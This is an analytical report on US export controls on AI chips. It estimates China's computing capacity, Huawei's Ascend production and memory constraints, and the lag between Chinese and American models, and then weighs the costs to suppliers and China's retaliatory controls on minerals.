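Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment on and around the buildings to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips the buildings held. The three buildings already running probably hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of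 the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Counting only the uncertainty about Horinger, the share could be between 3% and 12%. National estimates also show a large gap, which matters because comparing single sites would mislead if China spread its chips over more sites. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

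China plans to expand its AI computing capacity quickly. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030. If the target counts operations on 16-bit numbers, it equals the capacity of about 10 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship more than twice that capacity in 2026 alone.

### Huawei's chips

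Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output for the year comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of the four-year-old H100. By this measure it is also slower than its predecessor, the 910C, which has about 76% of the H100's TPP. This is probably because Huawei changed manufacturers. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Larger processors are more likely to contain defects, especially when a less mature factory makes them. Huawei therefore seems to have cut each of the chip's two processors from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, accepting a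 slower chip that SMIC could make in quantity.

SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, which is slow and expensive. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chip. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030.

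In 2026, however, Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of production by type of memory. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
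| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign, smuggled | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About two fifths of this capacity depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. The restriction would therefore take about two years to have its full effect. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

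TPP somewhat understates how well Huawei's chips run finished models. The 950DT reads its memory about as fast as an H100. If it costs around $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it also offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei plans to link up to 8,192 chips in one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, although chips far apart in Huawei's system will communicate more slowly. But Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, so customers probably get less of the chips' theoretical speed.

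Switching from Nvidia to Huawei chips can be difficult. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Hart describes a reported plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

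Training AI models on Chinese chips may also be becoming practical. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Even if the claim is accurate, the training may have cost much more than on Nvidia chips.

### The gap between models

Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced a larger model, Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) estimated from early results that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

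Other reports describe the two countries as almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. Small percentages like these can hide large differences in ability, because strong models all score near the maximum on easier tests. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much depends on the test:

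| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

CAISI combines all its tests into one scale, on which every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek's model, so its odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

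CAISI belongs to a government that wants its controls to look effective, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. Two of the tests are not public, so developers could not easily have trained for them. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. The estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain than CAISI's, because scaling01 made it within days of the announcement and got about one and a half months from a different index. A lag of several months fits the evidence best.

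### Distillation and rented chips

A gap of several months looks small for a country with perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. One explanation is that Chinese developers also rent Nvidia chips abroad and use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A company that distils an American model benefits from the chips used to train that model.

The narrow gap partly reflects what the controls did not block, so it does not show that China can match American models with its own hardware.

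The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that distillation and renting overseas computing capacity have both become harder for Chinese developers. Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their defences against distillation. The new limits on renting could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing capacity.

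These accounts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's is a forecast, but they give a prediction researchers can check. If rented chips mattered as much as Moonshot expects, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen during 2027. The effect of the remote-access rule will be hard to separate from that of the defences against distillation, because both came into use at about the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the two as a joint threat to Chinese developers.

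### The Chinese military

The controls have not kept Nvidia chips from China's armed forces, whose procurement notices continued to name restricted models after every round of American rules. The controls probably never could have, because China has so many chips. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. A military laboratory that wanted 1,000 would need only 0.05% of them, and the state can give it priority.

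The controls could have a larger effect on the military through the models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published by the British and American government testing institutes in July 2026, reported that Kimi K3 was well below the best models at hacking tasks. It scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A lack of chips may explain some of that difference, but so may Moonshot's choice of training data. The tests also did not cover any models that China's military may have trained in secret.

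### Whether the controls caused the shortage

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the controls work and that Washington should keep them. It calculates that US exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing capacity than it could produce itself before 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, since 3 million H200s would be more than three times Huawei's output for the year. It also says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, in which Huawei already makes nearly 4% as much as Nvidia.

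Chinese AI developers say they are short of chips. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 DeepSeek cut off long conversations and set daily limits for people who do not pay. American companies also limit heavy users, so this alone is weak evidence of a shortage. But Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Chinese buyers also pay smugglers for chips, which they would have little reason to do if they could buy enough legally.

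The controls explain only part of the gap in capacity, because American companies also have far more money to spend. Stanford's index puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Without controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought many more Nvidia chips, but still far fewer than their American competitors.

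### Whether the controls helped China's chip industry

Critics say the controls gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies overwhelmingly preferred Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that its share of the Chinese market has since fallen from 95% to zero. Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, grew more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, to 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million), and the company made a profit. Higher sales give a chipmaker money for research and more customers to find faults in its software, which it can fix. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make Huawei's software competitive.

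China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the American controls of October 2022. The government set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 and set targets for domestic production in 2015, but missed most of them. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. In July 2022, the analysis firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was already making 7-nanometre-class chips. Earlier American measures may have made the effort more urgent, since Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020.

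The controls probably did more than subsidies to change what customers bought. Subsidies had paid for Chinese chips but had not led many AI companies to use them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep training their models on Western chips where they can, and will use domestic ones at extra cost where they cannot.

Since the summer of 2025, Beijing has protected this market too. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip. They later restricted imports of the much faster H200. Relaxing the American controls would therefore not necessarily restore Nvidia's old market. But Beijing might have been slower to reject American chips if Washington had not shown that it could cut off the supply.

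Protection from foreign competition also cannot give Chinese chipmakers the machines they lack. The policy that gave Huawei more customers also restricts its access to memory and SMIC's access to lithography machines, so Huawei's output can grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia's. The critics' case would be much stronger if Chinese chipmakers had gained customers without any controls on equipment.

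The critics also argue that scarcity taught Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Some evidence supports this. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than an American model of similar ability on five of the seven tests in CAISI's comparison, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Z.AI says that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the hardware constraints to both cheaper models and Chinese developers' habit of publishing them. But American developers can read the published methods and apply them to many more chips, so efficiency does not obviously reduce their lead.

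### Costs to suppliers

Nvidia's accounts give the clearest example of lost revenue. After the US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and supplies it could no longer use. In the quarter that ended in July, its H20 sales fell by $4 billion and it sold no H20s in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Its revenue from data-centre chips was still 50% higher than a year earlier, at $33.8 billion. Customers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, so losing the Chinese market did it much less harm.

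Most suppliers are less fortunate. Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors studied what happened to American companies after the US government put their Chinese customers under export controls. They identified the suppliers from a database of supply relationships and compared them with similar companies whose customers were not affected. In the 20 days around an announcement, the affected suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million for the average company and about $130 billion in total. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing later fell too.

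The suppliers also became more likely to end relationships with other Chinese customers, including ones that no control covered. The economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with buyers in the United States or friendly countries. Much of the lost trade was trade that the controls did not target, as in Finan's estimate for the 1980s. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so the $130 billion does not measure lost sales. The study also covers export controls on Chinese companies in general, so it cannot isolate the effect of the AI chip rules.

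The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated in 2025 that losing all sales to China would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in the first year and cut their research spending by about a quarter. Existing controls are much narrower than a total ban, since most ordinary chips can still go to China.

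There is less evidence on the cost to Chinese companies. Epoch AI used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how a disruption in chip supplies would spread through each economy, and found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. That estimate concerns possible future shocks, such as a crisis over Taiwan, and does not measure what the controls have cost China so far. Crosignani and his co-authors cite other research suggesting that China has responded by innovating more at home and buying similar technology from countries other than the United States. If so, American suppliers are losing sales to foreign competitors.

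### China's controls on minerals

China can also restrict goods that other countries need. It produces about 98% of the world's gallium, a metal used in radar and fast electronics, and refines about 90% of its rare earths, which go into the magnets in electric motors and guided missiles. Several of its controls closely followed American or allied ones:

| Date | Chinese measure | What had just happened |
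|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | The Netherlands published its controls on chipmaking machines three days earlier |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | BIS announced its controls on memory and equipment the day before |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | President Trump announced large tariffs two days earlier |
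| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign products containing Chinese ones | BIS announced the 50% ownership rule ten days earlier |

The timing suggests that the chip controls provoked some, but not all, of these measures. The rare-earth licences of April 2025 were mainly a response to tariffs, and they may have done the most immediate damage. Ford stopped work at a Chicago car plant for a week that May because it could not get enough magnets. China had also used rare earths to pressure Japan in 2010, long before any controls on AI chips.

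The direct economic cost of losing a minor metal can be modest. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion a year, about 0.01%. Rare earths matter more, because a factory may be unable to finish a car without a magnet worth a few dollars. They also gave China bargaining power. When Washington suspended the 50% rule, Beijing suspended its ban on the three metals and its October controls. The United States therefore also lost some freedom to tighten its own controls.

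China's controls have some of the same weaknesses as America's. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had risen sharply after the ban of December 2024. Neither country mines much antimony, and at least one company involved had a Chinese parent. The restrictions also encouraged other countries to develop their own supplies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so China will probably keep much of this leverage for the rest of the decade.
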